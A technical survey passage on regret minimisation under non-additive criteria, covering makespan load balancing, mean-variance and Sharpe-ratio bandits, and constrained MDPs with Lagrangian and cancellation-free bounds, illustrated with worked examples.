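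The total regret is at most 241√T. An even split always keeps the makespan at or below T/2, so this bound becomes useful only after about 232,000 rounds, though the rule may do much better in practice. For more machines, Even-Dar and colleagues arrange copies of the rule in a binary tree, where each copy divides work between two halves of a group. This gives a bound of 242 log₂k/√T on average regret.

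### Rates for many machines

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, define regret for any function of the whole sequence of losses, which covers both global costs and approachability. They show that this regret can vanish if three quantities are small, which measure how fast averages converge, how well the learner could do if it knew what was coming, and how complex the comparator set is. For the makespan, this approach gives an average regret of order √(log k/T), but no efficient algorithm.

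Kwon (2020), in *Refined Approachability Algorithms and Application to Regret Minimization with Global Costs*, gives an algorithm with explicit bounds for every ℓ_p norm with p above 1. The ℓ_p norm raises each load to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It equals the sum of the loads when p = 1 and approaches the makespan as p grows. The average regret is at most

(4/√T) × max{ k^(1/p − 1/2), √(2e ln k) }.

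Kwon's algorithm replaces the Euclidean distance to the target set, which Blackwell's earlier method minimises, with a distance built from the norm that defines the regret.

For the makespan with 1,024 machines, the bound is about 25/√T, compared with 2,420/√T for the binary tree, so it guarantees the same average regret in about 10,000 times fewer rounds. But an even split of the work never has an average makespan above 1/1,024, so even this bound is not useful until it drops below that value, which takes about 630 million rounds.

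For p just above 1, the bound is close to 4√(k/T). At p = 1 the problem is the standard one, where regret of order √(log k/T) is possible, so the bound is probably loose for p near 1. Kwon found no lower bound in the literature for any particular cost function, and explains that the usual proof technique doesn't seem to work because it uses random losses to make all the learner's actions equally good, while here how good an action is still depends on the learner's past loads.

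### Correcting for luck

*Learning with Global Cost in Stochastic Environments*, by Even-dar, Mannor and Mansour, gives an example in which the losses in each round are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. A learner that knows these probabilities has nothing left to learn under a summed criterion, but under the makespan it still has to correct for chance imbalances in past loads. Suppose that in 10,000 rounds the losses are (1, 0) 5,050 times and (0, 1) 4,950 times, a typical imbalance. A learner that always splits the work evenly has loads of 2,525 and 2,475. The best split in hindsight gives both machines a load of 2,499.75, so the regret is about 25. In general, the even split has regret of order √T over T rounds.

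Sending each job to the machine with the lower load so far also causes regret of order √T. This rule keeps the loads equal, but it puts each whole job on one machine, so the sum of the loads depends on how often the chosen machine happens to be the one where the job adds more load.

Their own algorithm divides the run into phases. If a machine had unusually high losses in one phase, it gets a slightly smaller share in the next, which offsets the earlier imbalance. This leaves only the imbalance from the last phase, plus a constant for each phase. With phases that shrink towards the end, total regret is of order log T log log T if the learner knows the distribution, and log²T log log T if it doesn't. These bounds hold only at the end of a run of known length. A version whose bound holds throughout the run has regret of order T^(1/3).

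### Why concave costs are impossible

Some costs are concave, meaning that they grow more slowly as the load increases. If each supplier gives a volume discount, for example, the total cost might be the sum of the square roots of the amounts ordered from each. In the 2009 paper, Even-Dar and colleagues prove that for a wide class of concave costs, no learner can drive average regret to zero.

Suppose that both machines have had a loss of 0.01 in every round so far. Putting all the work on one machine gives a cost of √0.01 = 0.1, while an even split gives 2√0.005, or about 0.141. Any split that gives each machine at least a third of the work has a cost of at least 0.139. The run might end at this point, so to keep its regret below 0.039, the learner must have put more than two thirds of the work on one machine.

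The opponent then raises that machine's loss to 1 for an equal number of further rounds and leaves the other's at 0.01. The comparator uses the other machine throughout, at a cost of 0.1. Even if the learner immediately moves all its work there, it already has a load on the first machine and ends with a cost of at least 0.139. Its average regret is therefore at least 0.039 in one case or the other, however long the run.

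The learner has to concentrate its work on one machine before it knows which machine's losses will stay low, and under a concave cost even a small load on the wrong machine can raise the cost substantially. The convexity argument also fails, because when both machines have equal losses, the target set includes using only the first or only the second but excludes spending half the time on each.

### Actions with several losses

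In the load-balancing model, each machine's share of the work affects only that machine's load. In most min-max problems, one action affects several totals at once, and then C* may fail to be concave even though C is a maximum. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, show that this is enough to make sublinear regret impossible. Their example has two actions and two possible patterns of losses:

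| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Second pattern | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |

If the first pattern occurs in every round, the lowest worst-case average is 4, from always playing action 1. The learner must therefore play action 1 almost all the time, in case the pattern never changes. Suppose the second pattern then occurs for an equal number of rounds. Always playing action 2 would have given averages of (2.5, 2.5) over all rounds. But the learner starts the second half with averages of (3, 4), and its best option is to keep playing action 1, which gives final averages of (3.5, 3.5). Its average regret is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. The opponent can repeat this forever with longer and longer periods, so the regret never converges to zero.

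Apart from the scale of the losses, this example is an MDP with one state and two loss functions. Therefore, when losses may change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in general under the whole-history min-max criterion. UC-O-REPS can guarantee it under the per-episode criterion. In this example, the largest loss in every round is 4 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so under that criterion the learner only has to play action 1.

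Mannor and colleagues respond by changing the comparator. An older approach replaces C* with the smallest concave function above it. In this example that function is 4 everywhere, which is too easy a target because always playing action 1 scores 3.5 when the two patterns are equally common.

Their benchmark is computed as if the run consisted of several periods and the learner played the best response to the average losses of each. C is then applied to the overall average. Since the learner doesn't control how the losses divide into periods, the benchmark uses the worst division that gives the same overall average. In the example with equally common patterns, the benchmark is 3.5, the same score that the learner could not avoid.

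Their algorithm works in blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before each block, it calculates the gap between each total and the total that best responses to the earlier blocks would have produced. During the block, it runs an ordinary learner for summed losses, using these gaps as weights. The average excess over the benchmark shrinks like T^(−1/4). A rate of T^(−1/2) is possible in principle, but perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation.

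### Switching between distant states

In episodic problems, the learner can alternate between policies without extra loss because the environment resets. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) considers one long run without resets. Each step produces several rewards, and the learner maximises a concave function of their averages over the run. With the signs reversed, the learner minimises a convex function of average losses, such as their maximum. The transitions and the distribution of losses are unknown but fixed, so there is no opponent, unlike in the previous example. The comparator is the lowest score that any occupancy measure for the long run can achieve.

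Suppose a van serves two distant districts. Each day it spends in one district causes a delay of 1 in the other, and driving between them takes two days, each of which causes a delay of 1 in both. Spending half the time in each district and none on the road would give average delays of (0.5, 0.5), so the comparator scores 0.5. The van can only approach this score, because it wastes days driving if it switches often, and switching rarely may leave one district with a much larger total delay than the other when the designer checks the totals. The table shows both effects after about 10,000 days.

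| Days in a district before switching | Regret from driving | Largest regret from imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.0005 |
| 141 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

The best length of stay grows like the square root of the time elapsed, so the average regret per day shrinks like 1/√T. If the end of the run were known in advance, the van could switch once, halfway through. The difficulty is that the bound must hold at all times.

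No stationary policy solves this problem. If a policy never leaves one district, the other is always late, and if it leaves with some fixed probability each day, it spends a fixed fraction of its time driving. Cheung proves that in some environments of this kind, every stationary policy has average regret that doesn't vanish.

Cheung's algorithm chooses when to switch as follows:

1. It calculates the slopes of the criterion at the current average losses. These give each loss a weight, with more weight on losses that are too high.
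2. It finds a good stationary policy for the weighted sum of the losses, using optimistic estimates of the losses and transitions, and follows it.
3. After every step it recalculates the weights but doesn't act on them. It adds up the differences between the new weights and those in use.
4. When this sum passes a threshold, or when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, it starts again with the current weights.

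Without the threshold, the van might turn round as soon as the other district fell behind, and spend much of its time on the road. If the doubling rule alone could trigger a change, there would be about log T changes, which is too few. The threshold gives roughly the right number of changes when the criterion is smooth. After t steps, another m steps change the averages, and therefore the weights, by at most order m/t. The sum of the differences is then at most order m²/t, so reaching the threshold takes at least about √t steps.

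For smooth criteria, total regret over T steps is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For example, when the criterion penalizes the squared amount by which each average loss exceeds a chosen limit, average regret is of order D√(G|X||A|/T). Here G is the largest number of states that one action can lead to, and D is the diameter, the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two most distant states. This bound is essentially the same as a standard one for summed losses. For criteria with kinks, such as the maximum, Cheung's algorithm changes the weights more gradually and has total regret of order T^(2/3).

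The conflict between driving and imbalance disappears if every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. Some stationary policy is then optimal, and the learner doesn't need to keep switching. Under a similar condition, Santos and colleagues found that one endless run can replace many short ones.

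## Mean and variance measured over the whole run

An investor may care about how much a fund's value swings from month to month as well as its average gain. A designer with the same concern can score the learner's whole sequence of results once, rewarding a high mean and penalizing variance. Variance is concave, like the load-balancing costs that made sublinear regret impossible, so sublinear regret can be impossible here too.

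Research on this topic uses rewards instead of losses, so a high mean is good, and the mean enters a score with the opposite sign. The variance is the same either way.

Most of this research concerns one-step decisions. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K options, and its choice does not affect later rounds. Theorists call the options "experts" if the learner sees every option's reward after each round, and the "arms" of a "bandit" if it sees only the reward of the option it chose. With experts, the learner can also spread weight across the options and receive the weighted average of their rewards. Both problems are MDPs with a single state and one-step episodes.

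### An impossibility result for experts

In *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman (2006) ask whether a learner can match the best expert when the score is the mean reward minus the standard deviation. They call this score "mean-variance", although it doesn't contain the variance. They say a learner has no regret if it keeps up with the best expert at every sufficiently late time, and they prove that no online learner can do this.

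Their proof uses a volatile expert and a steady one. For n rounds, the volatile expert pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, and for the next n rounds it always pays 1. The steady expert pays 1/4 throughout. If the volatile expert pays 2 exactly as often as 0, the scores are as follows:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile expert after n rounds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steady expert after n rounds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
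| Volatile expert after 2n rounds | 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Steady expert after 2n rounds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learner that moves from steady to volatile after n rounds, at 2n | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The steady expert leads after n rounds and the volatile one after 2n. A learner that switches between them at the right moment gains nothing, because the jump in its rewards raises the standard deviation as much as the mean. Whenever half of a learner's rewards are a and the other half are a larger number b, its score is a.

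The learner could put a small share w of its stake on the volatile expert from the start. That raises its mean after n rounds by 0.75w but also creates a standard deviation of w, so its score at that point falls by w/4. A share of about 6% is enough to match the volatile expert after 2n rounds, but leaves the learner 0.015 behind the steady expert after n. The best compromise is a share of about 4.4%, which leaves the learner about 0.011 behind the better expert at both times, however large n is. The coin flips in the first half prevent the learner from backing the volatile expert only in the rounds when it pays 2.

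The theorem also holds if the designer multiplies the standard deviation by any positive constant. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman trace the problem to a switching cost. With summed rewards, a learner can switch entirely to another expert and earn what that expert earns from then on. Here the learner's earlier rewards still count towards its standard deviation, so switching to an expert with a different level of reward adds volatility that the expert itself doesn't have. The criterion alone penalises switching, unlike in Cheung's van example, where the van lost time driving between two distant districts.

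For the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, they prove something stronger. Even a learner that knows every reward in advance can fall short. Their example has three periods of equal length:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Ratio after two periods | Ratio after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Expert B | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.24 |

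To have a ratio above 6 after two periods, the learner must keep its average reward below 0.012 until then. Even if those rewards were constant, the jump to 0.05 in the third period would limit its final ratio to at most 1.38, or 71% of expert A's. A learner that knew when the designer would check could follow the better expert for that time, but no learner can do well at both times.

### Forgetting old volatility

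Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman get a positive result by replacing the standard deviation with a penalty equal to the squared distance between each reward and the average of the last m rewards. A learner that moves from rewards of 1/4 to rewards of 1 is then penalised only until the old rewards drop out of that average. With m = 40, the penalties add up to about 7.5, which becomes negligible per round as the run gets longer.

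The algorithm subtracts each expert's own penalty from that expert's reward and gives the result to a standard experts algorithm. The proof relies on such algorithms changing their weights slowly, which keeps the learner's recent average close to a weighted average of the experts' recent averages. By Jensen's inequality, the learner's penalty can then be only slightly larger than the weighted average of the experts' penalties. Average regret is of order m√(log K/T), which tends to zero as long as m grows more slowly than √T. The drawback is that a slow drift over many windows hardly counts as risk.

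They also show that an existing algorithm called Prod balances mean and variance to some extent. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, then for a suitable step size, 1.11 times Prod's mean reward minus 0.47 times its variance is at least 0.91 times any expert's mean reward minus 0.53 times that expert's variance, up to a term that vanishes over time. Since the weights differ on the two sides, this bound doesn't guarantee zero regret for any single trade-off between mean and variance.

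In tests on 469 shares from the S&P 500 between 1999 and 2005, dividing the money equally among all the shares every day did better than the windowed algorithm, Prod and two other standard methods. The windowed algorithm did much better with a negative learning rate, which moves money towards shares that have done badly. At some settings it made more money than the best single share. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman suggest this was because share prices tended to return to earlier levels. Their guarantees don't cover negative rates.

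### Exploration risk

Vanishing regret is possible when each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013) score a sequence of rewards by its variance minus ρ times its mean, so a lower score is better and a larger ρ means more tolerance of risk. Average regret is the score of the learner's T rewards minus the score of T rewards from the best arm.

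The variance of the learner's rewards is the average variance of the arms it played plus a term that comes from playing arms with different means, which Sani and colleagues call "exploration risk". If the learner plays one arm in a fraction f of the rounds and another in the rest, and their means differ by Γ, the exploration risk is f(1 − f)Γ².

Suppose each of two arms gives a constant reward, the two rewards differ by Γ, and ρ = 0, so that only variance matters. Both arms have zero variance, so a learner that stuck to either would have zero regret. Sani and colleagues' first algorithm, MV-LCB, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each arm's estimated score and plays the arm with the lowest result. The margin shrinks each time the learner plays the arm. Here both estimates are always zero, so the algorithm picks the arm it has played less. It alternates between the two forever, and its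 average regret stays at Γ²/4.

Their other algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this by playing every arm equally often for a total of K(T/14)^(2/3) rounds, then playing only the arm with the best estimated score. With two arms and 14,000 rounds, it plays each arm 100 times and then one of them 13,800 more times. In the example, its average regret is about 0.007Γ² instead of 0.25Γ².

For any set of arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret of ExpExp is at most 2K/T^(1/3). MV-LCB has no such guarantee, but it does better when one arm is clearly best. Sani and colleagues give its average regret for a fixed problem as order (log T)²/T, but their theorem implies order (log T)/T.

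These bounds apply to a "pseudo-regret" that uses the arms' true means and variances instead of the observed ones. Converting it to actual regret adds an error of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is larger than the MV-LCB bound.

### Why nearly tied arms are expensive

Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, removed that error and proved matching lower bounds. The table shows how total regret grows with T under the best algorithms:

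| | Summed rewards | Mean-variance of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed problem with a clear best arm | log T | log T |
| Worst case over all problems | √T | T^(2/3) |

MV-LCB attains the logarithmic rate and ExpExp attains T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million rounds mean a worst-case total regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose that the scores of two arms differ by Δ and their means by 1. The learner needs about 1/Δ² plays of each arm to tell which is better. With summed rewards, each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so identifying the better arm adds about 1/Δ in total, while playing the worse arm throughout adds ΔT. These two amounts both equal √T when Δ is 1/√T.

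Under mean-variance, each play of the other arm also adds about 1 to the total exploration risk, however small the gap Δ between the arms' scores. Identifying the better arm takes about 1/Δ² plays, so it adds about 1/Δ² to the regret. This equals ΔT, the regret from always playing the worse arm, when Δ is T^(−1/3), which gives a total regret of T^(2/3).

### Three meanings of variance

Low variance over a run could mean a small spread of rewards within the run, low variance in each round's reward across possible runs, or low variance in the final total. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, suggest a use for each. Spread within the run matters for a volatile security, the variance of each round for a clinical trial in which every patient's risk counts, and the variance of the total for retirement savings.

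The differences can be extreme. The table is for two arms that always pay 0 and 1:

| Learner | Spread within the run | Variance of each round's reward | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates on a fixed schedule | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks an arm at random and keeps it | 0 | 1/4 | T²/4 |
| Picks an arm at random every round | About 1/4 | 1/4 | T/4 |

Sani and colleagues measure the spread of rewards within the run, while Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao add up the mean-variance of each round's reward. If the learner plays one of two arms with probability p in some round, and their means differ by Γ, the uncertainty about its choice adds p(1 − p)Γ² to that round's variance. Vakili and colleagues call this "decision variance". It is a problem for any learner that plays whichever arm has the best record so far. When two arms have the same mean-variance, chance decides which is ahead,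 so p is about 1/2 in every round and total regret over T rounds is about Γ²T/4, even if the learner sees the rewards of both arms.

Their main theorem is that every learner has a total regret of at least T/(4e), or about 0.09T, in some problem with two arms. The proof doesn't establish this. It uses two environments in which one arm is the same and the other has a slightly higher variance in one environment and a slightly lower one in the other. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0, the two arms' variances differ by about 0.0023. A learner that always plays the unchanging arm has no decision variance, so its total regret is 0 in one environment and about 23 in the other, but the proof implies a regret of at least 920 in one of them. The proof fails because it modifies the learner's policy in a way that can depend on the environment, then applies a lemma that holds only when the policy is the same in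 both.

Sublinear regret is possible under this definition, at least when rewards are bounded and the learner sees both arms' rewards. The learner can play arm 2 only if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold, and vary the threshold between −w and w on a fixed schedule from round to round. Estimation errors then affect the choice only in rounds when the threshold is close to the true advantage, whatever its value. In all other rounds the choice is almost certain in advance. The errors are of order 1/√T for most of the run, so they matter in about a 1/(w√T) fraction of rounds. Playing the wrong arm because of the threshold adds at most w to the regret per round. With w = T^(−1/4), total regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

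### What a fully informed learner would do

With summed rewards, a learner that knew every arm's distribution would always play the arm with the highest mean. When the criterion applies to the whole run, the best policy for that learner may depend on the rewards already received. Vakili and Zhao give an example with two rounds and two normally distributed arms. The low arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the high arm has mean 1 and variance 2.1. The score to minimise is the sum of the squared distances of the two rewards from their average, minus the sum of the rewards.

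The paper compares a policy that switches arms, which scores less than 0.7, with always playing the low arm, which scores 1. Lower scores are better, and always playing the high arm beats both with 0.1. The conclusion that switching can beat always playing one arm is still correct. If the learner starts with the high arm and moves to the low arm whenever its first reward is below 0.05, its expected score is −0.12. Switching helps because a second low reward after a poor first one keeps the two rewards close together.

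The optimal informed policy is awkward to use as a comparator because finding it is intractable in general. *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) shows when always playing a single arm is nearly as good. Its theory covers criteria that depend on how often each reward occurred but not on the order, such as mean-variance, the Sharpe ratio, entropic risk and CVaR.

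Over a long run, the distribution of observed rewards is close to a mixture of the arms' distributions, weighted by how often the learner played each arm. If the criterion is continuous and no mixture scores better than the best single arm, always playing that arm is optimal in the limit. Cassel and colleagues could not find a commonly used risk criterion for which a mixture does better. Under the min-max criterion on several losses, however, a mixture can be much better than any single option.

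The informed learner in the two-round example gained so much because each reward was half of the data. In a long run, a single reward hardly changes the average, so the learner gains little by reacting to it. Vakili and Zhao prove that for mean-variance, replacing the best informed policy with the best single arm doesn't change the growth rates in their table.

### Adding up risk scores

A simpler way to define regret under a risk criterion is to give each arm a risk score based on its distribution. The learner's regret in each round is the difference between the score of the arm it played and the best score. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014) takes this approach with scores that can be any function of an arm's mean and variance, and proves logarithmic regret bounds for all continuous functions. Regret is again a sum over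 rounds, so the standard analysis needs few changes.

This definition leaves out exploration risk. In the example with two constant arms, each arm has zero variance, so a learner that alternates between them has no regret, although the variance of its rewards is Γ²/4. Cassel and colleagues warn in the revised version of their paper, *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, that adding up scores "may underestimate the regret".

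They use a different proxy, which first mixes the distributions of the arms the learner played, weighted by how often it played each one, and then applies the criterion to the mixture. In the example, this gives the correct value of Γ²/4. The proxy differs from the true regret only because actual rewards deviate by chance from their distributions.

In 2018, Cassel and colleagues bounded this difference in average regret by order K√(log(KT)/T) for a broad class of criteria, and by order K² log(KT)/T for smooth ones such as mean-variance. They stated the faster rate for every policy, but the revised version requires that the share of rounds in which the learner plays each arm settle quickly.

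Some such condition is necessary because a learner can base its choices on the rewards it happened to receive. Suppose it plays one arm for half the run, then switches to an arm with a higher mean only if its average reward so far is above the first arm's mean. It then switches only when luck has moved the first half's average closer to the second arm's mean, so on average its variance is lower than the proxy predicts, by an amount of order 1/√T.

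The algorithm plays the arm with the best optimistic estimate of its score. For a fixed problem with a clear best arm, its average regret is of order (log T)/T under mean-variance, entropic risk, and a version of the Sharpe ratio that adds a small constant to the variance.

For CVaR, Cassel and colleagues prove the same rate only if the rewards have a positive density around the relevant quantile, and √(log T/T) otherwise. They support this assumption with a simulation in which, without it, chance deviations shrink only like 1/√T. But the simulation has a single arm, so every learner has zero regret. It shows a limit of their proof technique, and the true regret may be smaller than their bound. Chen removed a similar assumption for CVaR in MDPs, but that regret is computed from the true distribution of each episode's total reward, so chance deviations in the observed rewards don't affect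 it.

They leave open how far these results extend to MDPs, where it's unclear whether a memoryless policy can perform nearly as well as the best informed one.

### Recent work on the Sharpe ratio

Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, study a learner that draws a mean and variance for each arm from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest resulting Sharpe ratio. Total regret is T times the difference between the best arm's true ratio and the expected ratio of the learner's own T rewards. It therefore includes exploration risk, as Sani and colleagues' definition does.

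Their "Sharpe ratio" is the mean divided by the sum of a constant and ρ times the variance. The usual ratio divides by the standard deviation, so it doesn't depend on the units of reward. With their ratio, changing the units can change which arm is best, because of the added constant.

For normally distributed rewards, they state upper and lower bounds of order log T on total regret in a fixed problem. These bounds don't conflict with the 2006 impossibility theorem, because the rewards in that theorem follow no fixed distribution.

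The proof of the upper bound contains an error. It bounds regret by a weighted sum of the number of times the learner plays each arm, including the best arm, which has a positive weight. A good learner plays the best arm in nearly every round, so the sum grows in proportion to T. The logarithmic rate is still plausible, because Cassel and colleagues' decomposition of regret includes only plays of the other arms, and Shah and colleagues bound the number of those plays by order log T.

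## How safe reinforcement learning sets its criteria

Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the damage a program does while it learns, once it is in use, or both. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide its methods into those that change the objective and those that keep the usual objective but change how the learner explores. They list three main ways to change the objective:

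- worst-case criteria, which judge a policy by its worst trajectory or, in robust MDPs, by the worst transitions in a set
- risk-sensitive criteria, such as entropic risk or a mean with a variance penalty
- constrained criteria, which optimise one quantity while keeping others within limits

Another group contains measures from finance, such as CVaR and the Sharpe ratio. The scheme has no separate category for the min-max criterion over several loss functions. The closest is the constrained criterion, which also keeps a separate total for each loss function.

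Methods that change exploration usually rely on outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher who steps in when the learner is in trouble. For example, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition began with neural networks that copied the policies of error-free teachers. García and Fernández argue that some outside knowledge is necessary, because a learner that starts with none has to visit a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous. Most methods that change the objective aim for a safe policy at the end of training and don't protect the learner during training.

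A new objective can also miss the danger. In an example that the survey takes from Geibel and Wysotzki, a learner moves around a grid where 21% of moves go in the wrong direction. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, and entering an error state ends the episode without a penalty. Neither variance nor the worst case reveals the problem, because a policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, and all policies have the same worst outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki instead measured the probability of ending in an error state. This criterion is additive, with a loss of 1 for entering such a state, and a designer can set a limit on it.

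### Limits on expected costs

A constrained MDP has a main loss function and one or more cost functions, each with a limit. A policy is safe if its expected total for each cost over an episode is within that cost's limit. The comparator is the safe policy with the lowest expected total loss.

Suppose a van can take a fast road past a school or a slow road around it. The loss is 0.2 on the fast road and 0.8 on the slow one. Passing the school has a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost per trip is 0.5. The best safe policy takes each road with probability 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.5. With summed losses and no limit, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here the only safe deterministic policy is to take the slow road.

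The Bellman recursion fails for the same reason as under the min-max criterion, but a linear program still works.

The learner now needs two scores. Let V(π) be the expected total loss of policy π, G(π) its expected total cost, B the limit and π_c the comparator. Total regret and total violation over T episodes are

Σ_t [ V(π_t) − V(π_c) ] and Σ_t [ G(π_t) − B ].

With several costs, the violation is the largest of these totals. Regret alone is not enough, because a van that ignores the limit and always takes the fast road has a regret of −0.3 per trip.

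### A price on the cost

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. For a price λ of at least zero, the learner minimises

V(π) + λ( G(π) − B ),

which is an ordinary additive problem. After each episode, an opponent raises the price if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. This resembles the game against a weight player for the min-max criterion, except that the main loss always has weight 1 and the prices don't have to add up to a fixed total.

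For the van, the fast road scores 0.2 + 0.5λ and the slow road scores 0.8 − 0.5λ. At λ = 0.6 both score 0.5, the expected loss of the best safe policy. The learner takes the fast road when λ is below 0.6 and the slow road when it is above. Suppose λ starts at zero and changes after each trip by half the violation. It then takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, so the van takes the fast road three times and then alternates between the slow and fast roads forever.

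Its average loss and average cost both approach 0.5, as they would under the best safe policy. But half of its trips have a cost of 1, twice the limit. The slow trips offset the violations on the fast ones when the costs are averaged.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, therefore also define both scores without cancellation, by counting only the positive part of each episode:

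Σ_t max( V(π_t) − V(π_c), 0 ) and Σ_t max( G(π_t) − B, 0 ).

The table gives the average scores per trip.

| Learner | Regret, with cancellation | Violation, with cancellation | Regret, without | Violation, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the roads | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Flips a coin before every trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the slow road | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always takes the fast road | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

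Violation with cancellation is measured over the whole history, so episodes can offset one another, while violation without cancellation is measured separately for each episode. This difference also explains why alternation did well under the whole-history min-max criterion and badly under the per-episode one.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Efroni and colleagues analyse learners that don't know the transitions, when losses and costs come from fixed distributions. One of their algorithms solves a linear program before each episode, using the lowest losses and costs, and the most favourable transitions, that fit the data so far. Under these estimates, the comparator is always safe and the chosen policy is always at least as good as the comparator. Any excess loss or cost in an episode is therefore at most the estimation error for that episode, so the proof needs no cancellation between episodes.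 The total excess loss and total excess cost are both of order L²√(S³|A|T), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states at each step. The drawback is that the program is large, with about 400,000 variables for ten steps, 100 states at each step and four actions.

Efroni and colleagues' algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers need much less computation, and many practical systems use the same idea. Total regret and violation are again of order √T, but only if negative terms in some episodes can cancel positive terms in others. Efroni and colleagues suspected that this was a weakness of the method and not just of their proof, and the example of the alternating van confirms it.

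The algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers also need Slater's condition: some policy must keep every cost strictly below its limit. The optimal multiplier is at most the extra loss of such a policy divided by its slack. For the slow road, this bound is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. As the slack shrinks, the multiplier can grow without bound. If the limit is zero, as in "never hit anyone", no policy has any slack, so the condition fails. The linear-programming result needs only a safe policy to exist, so it still covers this case.

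### Removing the oscillation

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the cancellation of constraint violations in some episodes by safer behavior in others to the oscillation of Lagrangian methods, which keeps individual policies from being even approximately safe. It modifies the Lagrangian and obtains sublinear regret bounds without this cancellation, but the algorithm takes a lot of computation.

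*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs less computation. It gives the learner a small bonus for randomness and slightly shrinks the penalty weight on the constraint after every episode. In the van example, suppose the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the choice, the penalty weight shrinks by 5% per trip, and the learner always picks the best policy for the current weight. The van then takes the fast road with probability 1.00, 0.97, 0.78, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.56 on its first six trips, and the probability stays near 0.56 afterward.

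The oscillation is gone, but the expected cost is now about 0.06 above the limit. A bonus of 0.01 would reduce the excess to 0.006, but the Lagrange multiplier would then have to change about ten times more slowly to keep the oscillation from returning. Balancing the two effects gives total regret and violation of order T^0.93, even when good episodes are not allowed to offset bad ones.

If safe episodes can't offset violations in others, a bound on the total violation also limits how many episodes can have large violations. Müller and colleagues point out that if the total is at most M, at most M/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T over T episodes means that at most 10,000 episodes in a million, or 1%, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound of T^0.93 gives no useful guarantee at that threshold until there have been more than 100 trillion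 episodes, because before then M/ε is larger than the number of episodes.

The method did better than this bound suggests when Müller and colleagues tested it on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which actions with low losses tended to have high costs. The standard price-based method kept breaking the limit throughout the run. Changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller. With the bonus, the oscillations died out. The standard method did better when cancellation was allowed. They chose the settings by trial because the theorem's settings would have needed far more episodes.

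*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives a computationally efficient algorithm that reduces both totals to order √T. Its penalty weight is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the largest slack any policy can achieve. The algorithm changes the policy only slightly after each episode.

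In effect, this is a fixed penalty of the kind that Eaton and colleagues suggest, which gives no credit for staying below the limit. For the van, ρ is 0.5 and the penalty is 4 per unit. If p is the probability of taking the fast road, the score is

0.8 − 0.6p + 4 max(p − 0.5, 0),

which is lowest at exactly p = 0.5. It is also convex in the occupancy measure, so it belongs to the class that Rosenberg and Mansour studied. Because the penalty is above the right price of 0.6, no policy can score better than the comparator by breaking the limit. Each episode's excess score is therefore at least zero, which leaves nothing to cancel. The designer must know ρ, however.

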